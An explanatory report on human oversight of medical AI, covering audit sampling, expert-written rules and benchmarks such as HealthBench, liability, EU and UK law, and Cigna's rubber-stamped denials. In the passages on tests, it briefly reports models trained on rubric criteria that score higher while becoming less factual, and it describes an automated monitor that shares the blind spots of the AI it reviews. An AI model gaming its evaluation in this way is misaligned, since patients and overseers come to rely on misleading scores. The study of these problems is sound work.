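An organisation can choose audit cases at random or from areas where it expects problems. Suppose a service renews 10,000 prescriptions a month. The 1,000 renewals for blood thinners contain 10 serious errors, and the other 9,000 renewals contain another 10. Physicians have time to review 1,000 cases.

| Cases reviewed | Serious errors among them, on average |
|---|---|
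| 1,000 chosen at random | 2 |
| All 1,000 blood thinners | 10 |
| 800 blood thinners and 200 others | about 8 |

Reviewing only the blood thinner cases gives physicians five times as many errors to find as a random sample of the same size would. But they learn nothing about the other drugs, where half of the errors are. If a software update caused the AI to make more errors with asthma inhalers, the physicians would miss the change. Even a modest random sample gives every kind of case some chance of review, including those that nobody thought risky.

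Random samples also give an honest estimate of the overall error rate, whereas results from a risky sample need adjustment. If physicians found all 8 errors in the mixed sample of 1,000, a careless report would put the error rate at 0.8%, four times the true 0.2%. The right method is to calculate the rate for each group and weight it by the group's share of all renewals:

**overall error rate = (share that are blood thinners × their error rate) + (share that are other drugs × their error rate)**

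With 8 errors in 800 blood thinner cases and none in the 200 others, this gives 10% × 1% + 90% × 0%, or 0.1%. This estimate is too low, because 200 cases are too few to reveal rare errors among the other drugs. The error rate for those drugs could be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases. A service that wanted a precise overall figure would need more random cases, while one that mainly wanted to catch dangerous mistakes would review more cases from the risky group.

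The signals that mark cases as risky can miss some risky cases. Doctronic's plan includes a quarterly analysis of the cases its AI escalated and an automated AI review of every patient interaction. The escalated cases help show whether the AI is too cautious, but a physician has already handled them, and they reveal little about the renewals the AI approved by itself. The automated reviewer covers those renewals but could miss whatever the first AI misses, much as the two AI agents that extracted data for clinical guidelines sometimes overlooked the same number.

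Utah's rules for the acne and physical therapy pilots combine a 10% sample with review of every adverse event or clinical disagreement. For prescription renewals, reviewing adverse events would miss the harm the medical board described, in which a patient stays on an outdated drug for months or years. The patient may feel no worse and have nothing to report, and a physician who reads only what the patient told the AI may also see nothing wrong. To find such cases, auditors would need information the AI didn't have. They could, for example, ask a random sample of patients for permission to read their full medical records, or offer them an appointment.

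## Experts as authors of rules, reference material and tests

An auditor who finds the same mistake in several cases can correct each one, or change the instructions that allowed it so that one decision affects every later case. A domain expert can have the same effect by limiting what the AI may do, editing the reference text it answers from, or writing a test it has to pass.

### A list of about 190 drugs

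Doctronic's AI in Utah may renew prescriptions only for drugs on a fixed list. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the company's clinical team drew up the list, which covers about 190 common drugs for long-term use. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics.

The list presumably reflects a medical judgement that patients on these drugs can usually continue without an appointment. Software can't apply that judgement directly, but it can check a drug's name against the list. It also uses a commercial database to screen for interactions, allergies and other reasons to avoid the drug. If the software flags anything, the patient goes to a physician.

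Some rules are harder to turn into a simple check. g-AMIE may not give individualised medical advice, and no list of forbidden words could cover all such advice, so a second AI has to interpret every reply. Anthropic's automated check on coding agents similarly interprets commands. An AI can misinterpret a rule, whereas matching a drug's name to a list rarely fails.

The default determines what happens in cases the rule writers didn't foresee. Doctronic's AI can't renew a drug that isn't on its list, even if the drug is missing only because it's too new for anyone to have considered it. The default for patients is the opposite, and anyone who raises no flag gets the renewal. As an example of what can go wrong, the chair of Utah's medical board told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said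 that when he sees people after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board goes further, saying that each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making. If so, no list of drugs could be good enough, because the right decision would always depend on the patient. This requirement seems too strict for an allergy tablet but about right for a blood thinner.

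Stricter rules for patients would send more of them to doctors, and the head of Utah's AI office told the same newspaper that the system already refers too many uncontroversial cases. The state has proposed a question about bleeding for some blood thinners. This would add fewer referrals because it affects only the patients at risk, but someone had to think of the ulcer before the question could be written.

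### Ten days or two weeks

At the eye hospital in Bangalore, a doctor's correction to one of CataractBot's answers reached later patients only if a senior cataract surgeon added it to the chatbot's reference material.

Sachdeva and colleagues report that the surgeon reviewed 290 answers from other experts and approved 205 (71%). He accepted about half of those unchanged and edited the rest, mostly to add information. His versions were on average 84% longer than the originals. He also replaced dates and staff names with terms that applied to every patient, and cut details that might confuse people.

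A few of the surgeon's edits changed the medical advice, and most of these reflected personal preference. One doctor had told a patient to wait a month after the operation before using a sewing machine, and the surgeon changed this to about three weeks.

Differences like this led to contradictory answers. CataractBot told one patient that he could wash his hair ten days after surgery, and a doctor marked the answer accurate and complete. Another doctor corrected the same advice to two weeks, and the surgeon added that correction too. The chatbot then answered "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept changing the answer to the one they preferred.

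Doctors at the hospital had presumably given different waiting times before, but each patient usually heard only one. Putting the answers into a shared text exposed the disagreement without resolving it. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest showing the surgeon any existing answers to the same question before he adds another. They also suggest giving each doctor a separate section, with standard answers that have a blank for the doctor's own number of days.

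Separate sections make sense for hair washing, since neither doctor was clearly wrong and patients should hear the same advice from the chatbot as from their own surgeon. They would be a bad idea if one doctor's advice were out of date, because the chatbot would keep repeating it to that doctor's patients. The hospital therefore has to decide whether the doctors differ in preference or disagree about the evidence before it keeps both answers.

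### How physicians wrote HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical AI, in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, helped build it. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, some written by AI and some by people trying to provoke mistakes. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the answers, and an AI model decides whether an answer meets each one.

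A criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench to grade Google's AI search summaries. About 30% of the criteria in that study described things an answer should avoid. The score is

**score = points for all criteria met ÷ maximum possible points**

An invented set of criteria for the man with the three-week cough might look like this:

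| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether he has coughed up blood | 8 | Yes |
| Advises an appointment because the cough has lasted three weeks | 7 | Yes |
| Explains which symptoms need emergency care | 5 | No |
| Recommends antibiotics without an examination | −8 | No |

The answer gets 15 of 20 possible points, or 75%. If it had also recommended antibiotics, it would have scored 35%.

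Using an AI as the grader seems to be a fairly small weakness. *Does the Citation Matter?* found that the grader agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with one another (0.707 and 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement).

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Little of this came from some physicians being stricter than others. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with either problem, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty alone made almost no difference, with disagreement on 13.4% of cases.

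Test writers could reduce disagreement by including the patient's age, medicines and history. This would help only a little, since missing information explained about 3% of the variation. It could also make the test less realistic, because patients leave things out and a good medical AI has to ask about them.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

The answer to the man with the cough would still score 75% if it had also told him to take a hundred times the safe dose of a medicine, because none of the four criteria mentions a dose. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They took AI answers to 500 HealthBench questions, had another model insert one medical error into a copy of each, and scored both versions. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked a sample and judged about 80% of the time that the error would change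 the patient's diagnosis or care.

The most common result was a tie between the original and the altered copy. The original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the copy did, and it won most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the hardest errors to detect, although clinicians agreed that they mattered. Newer criteria don't necessarily do better, since scores on HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor with about two criteria per question instead of eleven, distinguished the versions hardly better than chance.

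The planted errors were artificial, and the original answers may also have contained mistakes. But the problem is hard to avoid, because a physician can write a criterion only for an error she expects. When Farrow and colleagues added criteria that named the types of error, the grader caught 91% of the invented evidence but also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. Checking each claim by web search caught about 78% of the errors in a set of pairs whose scores had tied, but also flagged something in 55% of the unaltered answers.

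*GAPS* (2025) makes a different criticism, that HealthBench chose and weighted its criteria without a formal link to medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes it easier to see where a criterion came from, but guidelines also differ. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) built its test on one source of guidelines and acknowledges that that source may conflict with other guidelines or with local practice.

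### OpenAI's clinicians and mental-health conversations

OpenAI also uses physicians' judgements to improve ChatGPT. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that a network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 sample answers, and that researchers turn their comments into scoring criteria. By June 2026, the share of ChatGPT's health answers that automated monitors flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. OpenAI credits both better models and the physicians, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

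For mental health, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated the safety of ChatGPT's answers or advised on the general approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, had outside experts review its definitions, and used the guides to train the model and measure the result.

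| Subject of conversation | Fall in undesired answers, rated by experts | Answers that followed the guides, graded by AI | Estimated fall in undesired answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% before, 92% after | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% before, 91% after | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 42% | 50% before, 97% after | about 80% |

The experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The experts' ratings are the best evidence of improvement because the experts didn't rely on the guides alone. The automated test partly measures whether the model learned what OpenAI had taught it. None of the figures measures what happened to users.

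Pairs of experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two experts who each approved 80% of answers at random would agree 68% of the time.

### When psychiatrists want different things

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much lower agreement. After practising together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to mental-health messages on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm, using five-point scales. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the answers. The rest came from the raters and from measurement error. Answers about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed on most.

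The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether the AI made its limits clear. One gave 92% of answers a 2, because she wanted the AI to state that it wasn't a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When he gave an answer a 4, she nearly always gave it a 2, and the average of 3 matches neither psychiatrist's view of what the AI should do.

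Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench's physicians differed only slightly in strictness. One likely reason is that those physicians gave yes-or-no judgments on a stated criterion, while the psychiatrists rated broad qualities. Both psychiatrists could easily agree on whether an answer contains the reminder "I am an AI, not a professional". They would still disagree about whether it should, but a specific criterion would make clear what they disagreed about.

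Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would produce agreement, and one of the psychiatrists remarked, "There's no blood test for a good response." They recommend that experts state their approach before rating, and that developers disclose whose approach they adopted. They also suggest that the most disputed subjects should trigger more cautious behaviour or human review. They acknowledge that caution has risks too, since ending a conversation early could harm someone who has no other support.

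Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the profession. But even if a larger group split the same way, ChatGPT would still have to either give the reminder or leave it out.

### What a rule saves and what it repeats

The case for having experts write rules is that it scales better than any other role. The cost is

**expert time per case = hours spent writing and revising ÷ cases the rule covers**

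If physicians spend 100 hours a year on the rules for a service that renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, that works out to three seconds per renewal, compared with three minutes per review in the earlier example. Physicians cannot review every answer from ChatGPT, because people exchange billions of health messages with it each week. The 700,000 answers that physicians have reviewed so far equal less than a thousandth of one week's messages.

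The drawback is that an error in the rule affects every case it covers:

**errors from a bad rule = cases per month × share affected × months until someone fixes it**

If the renewal rules omit a question that matters to one patient in 1,000, the service makes 10 wrong renewals a month, or 60 in six months if nobody notices. A physician reading each case might catch some of them, because she can think of a problem the rules omit, such as an ulcer. But fixing the rule once prevents the error in all later cases.

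An incomplete test can do similar damage when developers also use it for training. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training a model to score well on such criteria made its answers more complete but less factual. The model would then score higher on the test while becoming less reliable.

The argument is right about expert time, but it doesn't justify keeping only the authors and dismissing the reviewers. An organisation that relies on written rules still needs some expert who looks at real cases. CataractBot's reference material improved because doctors kept correcting the bot's answers, which exposed gaps that the original authors had missed.

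### Settling disputes and revising the rules

When experts disagree about a medical fact, someone who knows the evidence and has no stake in the outcome should decide. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) followed this principle in dividing the work among 14 clinicians. Seven specialists wrote the criteria, three others checked the evidence, and two settled disputes. A physician with a direct conflict of interest couldn't take part in the final decision on the affected criteria.

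By that standard, Doctronic's clinicians are well placed to propose a list of drugs but shouldn't make the final decision on a disputed drug, because their employer sells the renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) says it has no interest in any company's financial outcomes, so it is more independent, but it needs the medical board's knowledge.

A written record of disputes helps later authors understand why a rule exists. In the review planned for *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise medical research, physicians will mark each draft criterion as keep, edit, delete or unsure. If several take part, they will work independently and settle their differences in writing before the criteria become final. A smaller check is to have a second clinician look for bad weights and missing criteria, as *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models*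 (2026) did. The paper describes this as turning one expert's opinion into "specialty consensus", which overstates agreement between two people.

Whether an AI should remind a distressed person that it isn't a professional is partly a question of values. Psychiatrists can predict how patients might react, but their training doesn't entitle them to decide for everyone how to weigh a feeling of rejection against the risk of dependence. The organisation that deploys the AI has to decide, and it should consult patients as well as clinicians and publish its decision.

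Some signs that a rule needs revision appear in ordinary use. At the Bangalore hospital, doctors repeatedly corrected the same advice about washing hair, which should have prompted someone to review the entry. In Utah, physicians who keep approving the same kind of referred case have found a rule that is probably too strict. A new guideline or drug warning can also be a reason to revise a rule. If each rule lists the evidence behind it, an expert can find the affected rules without rereading all of them.

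Experts also have reason to check the rules when a new model is introduced, even if the wording hasn't changed, because the model may apply them differently. Tests are harder to revise because scores from before and after a change aren't comparable. The simplest solution is to number each version of a test and rerun older models on the new version.

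## Who answers for an error

When a written rule, an AI and a doctor all contribute to a wrong answer, "accountable" can mean at least four things. One is having a legal duty to pay for the harm. Another is being subject to professional discipline, such as the suspension of a doctor's licence. It can also mean having a duty to explain to the injured person what happened, or having the power to prevent a repeat by changing the AI, its rules or the way a clinic uses it.

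Responsibility for an AI's error in a clinic can be split among four parties. An insurer may pay, a licensing body may suspend the doctor, the clinic's complaints office may write to the patient, and perhaps only an engineer at the AI company can correct the fault. The AI has no money and no licence to lose. Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* that in October 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts autonomously.

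### A painkiller for sore ribs

Suppose the man with the cough has sore ribs from coughing and asks his clinic's AI what he can take. He mentions that he is on "a heart tablet", which is a blood thinner. The AI doesn't ask which tablet. It asks a doctor only whether a 58-year-old man with sore ribs can take ibuprofen for a week. She says yes, and the AI recommends ibuprofen. Four days later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach, a known danger of combining the two drugs.

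All three contributed to the harm, since the man was vague, the AI left out the one fact that mattered, and the doctor didn't ask what else he was taking. Who is responsible also depends on what the clinic had the doctor do with the finished answer.

Under an approval gate, the doctor sees the draft and the transcript before the patient sees the draft, and she approves it. This is the worst position for her, because the patient's lawyer can argue that a careful doctor would have noticed the heart tablet in the transcript, and the licensing body can ask why she didn't. Yet she can't stop the AI from leaving out the next patient's tablet unless somebody acts on her report.

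With correction after delivery, the man gets the answer at once. If the doctor reads it two or three hours later, he has probably taken one dose, and a message from her may prevent the bleed. The clinic then has to explain why it sent advice that nobody had checked. If she reads the answer and misses the danger, she is answerable in much the same way as the approver. If she was operating all day and never saw it, whoever decided she could review messages and operate at the same time is more at fault.

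If the clinic audits 5% of finished cases, there is a 95% chance that nobody reads this one. The doctor then answers only for her reply to the AI's question. But an auditor who found the case could search for other conversations in which the AI left out a drug. She could also halt the AI's advice on painkillers if the clinic had given her that authority.

| | Approval | Correction after delivery | Sampled audit |
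|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to pay | The clinic, and the doctor if she was careless | The clinic, and the doctor if she missed the error or was late without good reason | The clinic, and perhaps the AI's maker |
| Professional discipline | The doctor, for approving the draft | The doctor, for a careless or late check | The doctor, but only for her reply to the AI |
| Duty to explain | The doctor and the clinic | The clinic, when it sends the correction | The clinic, working from its logs |
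| Power to prevent a repeat | The clinic and the AI's maker | The same, helped by the doctor's corrections | The same, helped by the auditor's findings |

The first row is approximate because liability law differs between countries and employers often pay for their doctors' mistakes. The last row is almost the same for every design. An approval gate puts more of the blame on the doctor without giving her more power over the AI. Professional bodies may lack that power too. Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, and the state refused.

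### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the crew put the plane into a stall. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish argued that automation had helped cause those errors, since pilots who seldom fly by hand get little practice for the times when they have to.

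The pilots did make serious mistakes, though, and they had at least a little control. The doctor in the ibuprofen case deserves some blame if she had time to read the transcript and didn't. But if the clinic gave her 300 drafts to approve in a two-hour session, she had 24 seconds for each. That isn't enough for a transcript that takes two minutes to read, so the clinic had made careful review impossible before the man wrote in. She could still have refused to work that way, but she might have lost her job.

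An approval gate can name a person who answers for each decision, which gives her a reason to be careful and gives the patient somebody to complain to. This is a good argument for approval gates when she also has the means to do the job. g-AMIE's accountable physician, for example, at least had the transcript and the power to edit. Naming a person without such means mainly makes it easier for everybody else to avoid the complaint.

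### What mock jurors thought of a missed brain bleed

In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how much people blame a radiologist who misses something an AI found. They asked American adults to imagine they were jurors in a malpractice case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. Depending on the version, the radiologist had worked without AI, an AI had also missed the problem, or an AI had found it.

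*AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells such software, reports that 50.0% of jurors held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed when the AI had missed it too, and 72.9% did when the AI had found it. For a missed cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. When they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for overruling the AI fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. This seems reasonable, because ignoring an alarm that is wrong half the time is much easier to defend than ignoring one that is nearly always right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) adds that when the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding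 with the patient from half to a third.

A second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether it matters when the radiologist looks at the scan. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. According to AJMC (2026), the treating doctor wanted to rule out a brain bleed before giving a drug that would worsen any bleeding. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

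The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. She reached the same conclusion in both versions. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient after the single reading and 52.9% after the double reading, a statistically significant difference.

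AuntMinnie also compares the 52.9% with 56.3% when the radiologist had no AI. The second experiment didn't include a group without AI, so the 56.3% probably comes from the earlier experiment, which makes the comparison less direct.

AuntMinnie attributes the result to jurors penalising doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding. That can't be quite right, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. More likely, jurors thought that one look wasn't enough to dismiss a warning, or that her first reading showed independent effort.

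The experiment doesn't show that reading twice finds more bleeds, because the researchers wrote the miss into the scenario. Bernstein told AJMC that a double reading takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. A hospital might therefore spend radiologists' time on legal protection that does little for patients. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's did no better than those who saw the AI's first. But a reading done before seeing the AI's answer leaves a record of what the radiologist thought on her own, which helps when someone has to explain the error.

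The results also give doctors a reason to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an older experiment in which an AI advised a physician on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. Mock jurors judged the physician more favourably when he had accepted the advice, particularly if it was to give standard care, and even if it was wrong and harmed the patient. The radiologists in the MASAI trial often overruled the AI's highest risk scores, which probably prevented many false alarms. They might have done so less often if they had been thinking about how a jury would judge them.

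Real juries also hear expert witnesses and argue with each other before reaching a verdict, so the percentages are a poor forecast of what would happen in court. The percentages are better evidence that people judge a doctor on how she used the AI as well as on whether she was right.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine among the areas concerned.

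The article doesn't apply yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which include many medical devices. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

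The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The maker of a high-risk system must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation
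- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

None of this requires a person to approve each decision. The list fits a physician who watches a chat and can interrupt it at least as well as one who approves drafts. An approval step could fall short, for instance if the doctor could reject single drafts but could not stop an AI that kept making the same mistake.

Confirmation before action is compulsory only when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

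A monthly audit would probably not be enough by itself, because an auditor who reads a case weeks later can't override the output in time. An audit combined with live monitoring and a stop button might be enough. No court has had to decide this, since the article doesn't apply yet.

Much will also depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments that test whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but to learn whether anyone presses it in time, a regulator would have to create situations in which the system should be stopped.

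### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits them, or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for human intervention and challenge the result.

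An organisation therefore has two lawful options. It can have a person with real influence take part before each decision, or it can automate under one of the exceptions and offer a human review afterwards.

The penalties for doing neither can be large. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million, after an investigation that began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and permanently removed some with low ratings, without adequate human review. Its deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber will appeal. In a report carried by Euronext, the company said suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent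 removals.

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out the conditions for meaningful involvement. The reviewer must have suitable training, consider the relevant facts, have the authority to change the outcome, and act before the organisation applies the decision to the person. These details may change, because in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

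Applied to the jobs an expert can do, the draft gives roughly these results:

| Expert's job | Is it meaningful involvement in the decision? |
|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Yes, if she considers the facts and can change the outcome |
| Deciding first, with the AI as checker | Yes |
| Watching live | Probably only if she considers each decision before it takes effect |
| Taking hard cases | Yes for those cases, no for the ones the AI keeps |
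| Correcting after delivery | No, because it comes too late |
| Auditing a sample | No, because some decisions get no check |
| Writing rules | No, unless the software merely applies a simple rule that a person set |

A "no" doesn't make the design unlawful, but the organisation must then explain the decision to the person, let them give their side, and provide a human reviewer if they ask for one. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives the organisation up to a month to respond, or three months for complex requests. That wait may be tolerable for a loan, but not for a man whose heart tablets run out on Friday. Decisions that use health data also need explicit consent or, failing that, a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

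Much medical advice probably falls outside these rules, because the man with sore ribs decides whether to take the ibuprofen. A refusal to renew his prescription is more clearly a decision about him, and the ICO gives access to medical treatment as an example of a significant effect.

A manager's sign-off can involve real judgment about one job applicant and none about another. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers who use software to score applicants as red, amber or green. Most of these employers thought their managers made the decisions, but the ICO often found signs that managers studied the high scorers and were unlikely to look at the low scorers' answers. In its example, a manager who glances at a "red" candidate and rejects him has only rubber-stamped the score, so the rejection is automated even though she pressed the button.

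### A signature every 1.2 seconds

An investigation of the American health insurer Cigna by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum gives the clearest example of doctors signing without reviewing. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A Cigna computer system called PXDX checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it. When the two didn't match, the system marked the claim for denial and passed it to a doctor to sign.

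Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 121,000. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after patients had received the care, so they didn't deny anyone treatment. It declined to give further details.

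Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the PXDX system, defended it by saying that nobody reviewed these claims individually because a review could cost more than the test, and that the company had paid such bills before PXDX. He also said that the list blocked care that Cigna considered unnecessary or even harmful. This is a fair argument for automating the decision, but a much weaker one for putting a doctor's name on it.

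If the former employees' account is right, the doctors were in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, because the denials needed their signatures. By the ICO's standard, which doesn't apply in the United States, the decisions would still have been solely automated, because nobody considered the patients' records.

In the case of one patient, Nick van Terheyden, the four kinds of accountability did not all fall to the same person. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. The doctor who signed the letter put her professional name to the refusal, but she had apparently seen nothing that would let her explain it. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although one could hardly have been documented without a test. About seven months after the test, an outside reviewer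 found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Whoever controlled the list had the power to prevent similar denials.

Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal such a denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look again at the other 285,000.

Signing the denials took about 100 hours (300,000 × 1.2 seconds). In the same time, doctors could have read 600 randomly chosen denials for ten minutes each and estimated the share that were wrong to within about four percentage points. This audit would have given Cigna and its regulators far more information than the 300,000 signatures did, though it would have protected few patients directly and wouldn't satisfy a law that requires a doctor to review every denial.

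### Can a rule about oversight do harm?

Laws that required a doctor's review gave Cigna's denials the appearance of medical judgement. Ben Green made a more general argument in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because officials can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the human as the safeguard.

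Green wanted to shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to show that it suits the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the agency's case.

The low detection rates at many approval gates support his first claim, but he puts it too generally. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a better prompt cut the share of unsafe requests that people approved from 55.0% to 24.2%. How well a person oversees an AI depends heavily on what she can see and how much time she has, both of which an organisation can change.

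His second claim is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems officials would have rejected without an oversight rule. Utah's defence of Doctronic's pilot is at least consistent with the claim, since the state cited the physicians' approval as the safeguard.

Another reply is that an agency may never be able to show that people can oversee a system if it cannot use the system until it has shown this. Trials with actors and planted errors can provide some of the evidence before any real patient is at risk, and a small pilot with full review can provide more. Green's proposal allows both, but it does not let an agency treat the reviewer's presence as the evidence.

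Abolishing oversight rules would not improve the algorithms either. A patient whose claim was wrongly denied would still want someone who could reverse the denial, as the outside reviewer did for van Terheyden.

### What to write down

Whoever has to judge an error afterwards needs to know what each person saw, what she could do about it, and how long she had. For the ibuprofen case, under an approval gate, the record might look like this:

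| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did the AI ask the doctor? | Whether a 58-year-old man with sore ribs can take ibuprofen for a week |
| What did it leave out? | "A heart tablet", from the man's second message |
| What did she see before approving? | The draft answer. The transcript was one click away and she didn't open it |
| What could she do? | Approve, edit or reject the draft, but not write to the patient |
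| How long did she have? | 24 seconds per draft on average, of which she used 19 |
| Who could change the AI's questions? | The clinic's medical director and the AI's maker |

If we see only the doctor's signature, she looks careless. The full record also shows that the AI asked her a faulty question and that somebody else had set her workload. This doesn't fully excuse her, since she could have asked what other drugs the patient was taking before she answered the AI.

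Official guidance covers parts of such a record. The ICO expects organisations to record how a person took part in a decision, and to use systems that can show the main factors in the decision. The ICO's *Human review* recommends logging each override of the AI and the reviewer's reasons, and giving reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for the work. A log of overrides alone would miss the ibuprofen case, because the doctor approved the draft. The organisation needs the same details for at least a sample of approvals.

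The time each person had is the easiest of these to misuse. Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had handled, and a clinic could likewise use its own log to push doctors to review faster. A timer also measures attention poorly, because a draft may stay open for ten minutes while the doctor answers the telephone. Recording the time available, which the clinic controls, avoids some of these problems and gives an investigator better evidence of whether careful review was possible.

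The log should also show when the clinic learned of a fault and what it did next. If three doctors had already reported that the AI was leaving drugs out of its questions, the clinic would be much more responsible for the error than the doctor who approved the fourth case.

The patient should also be able to see the record, preferably some of it before anything goes wrong. If the AI had shown the man its question before sending it to the doctor, he might have noticed that it left out his heart tablet.

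## What oversight work does to experts' skill and attention

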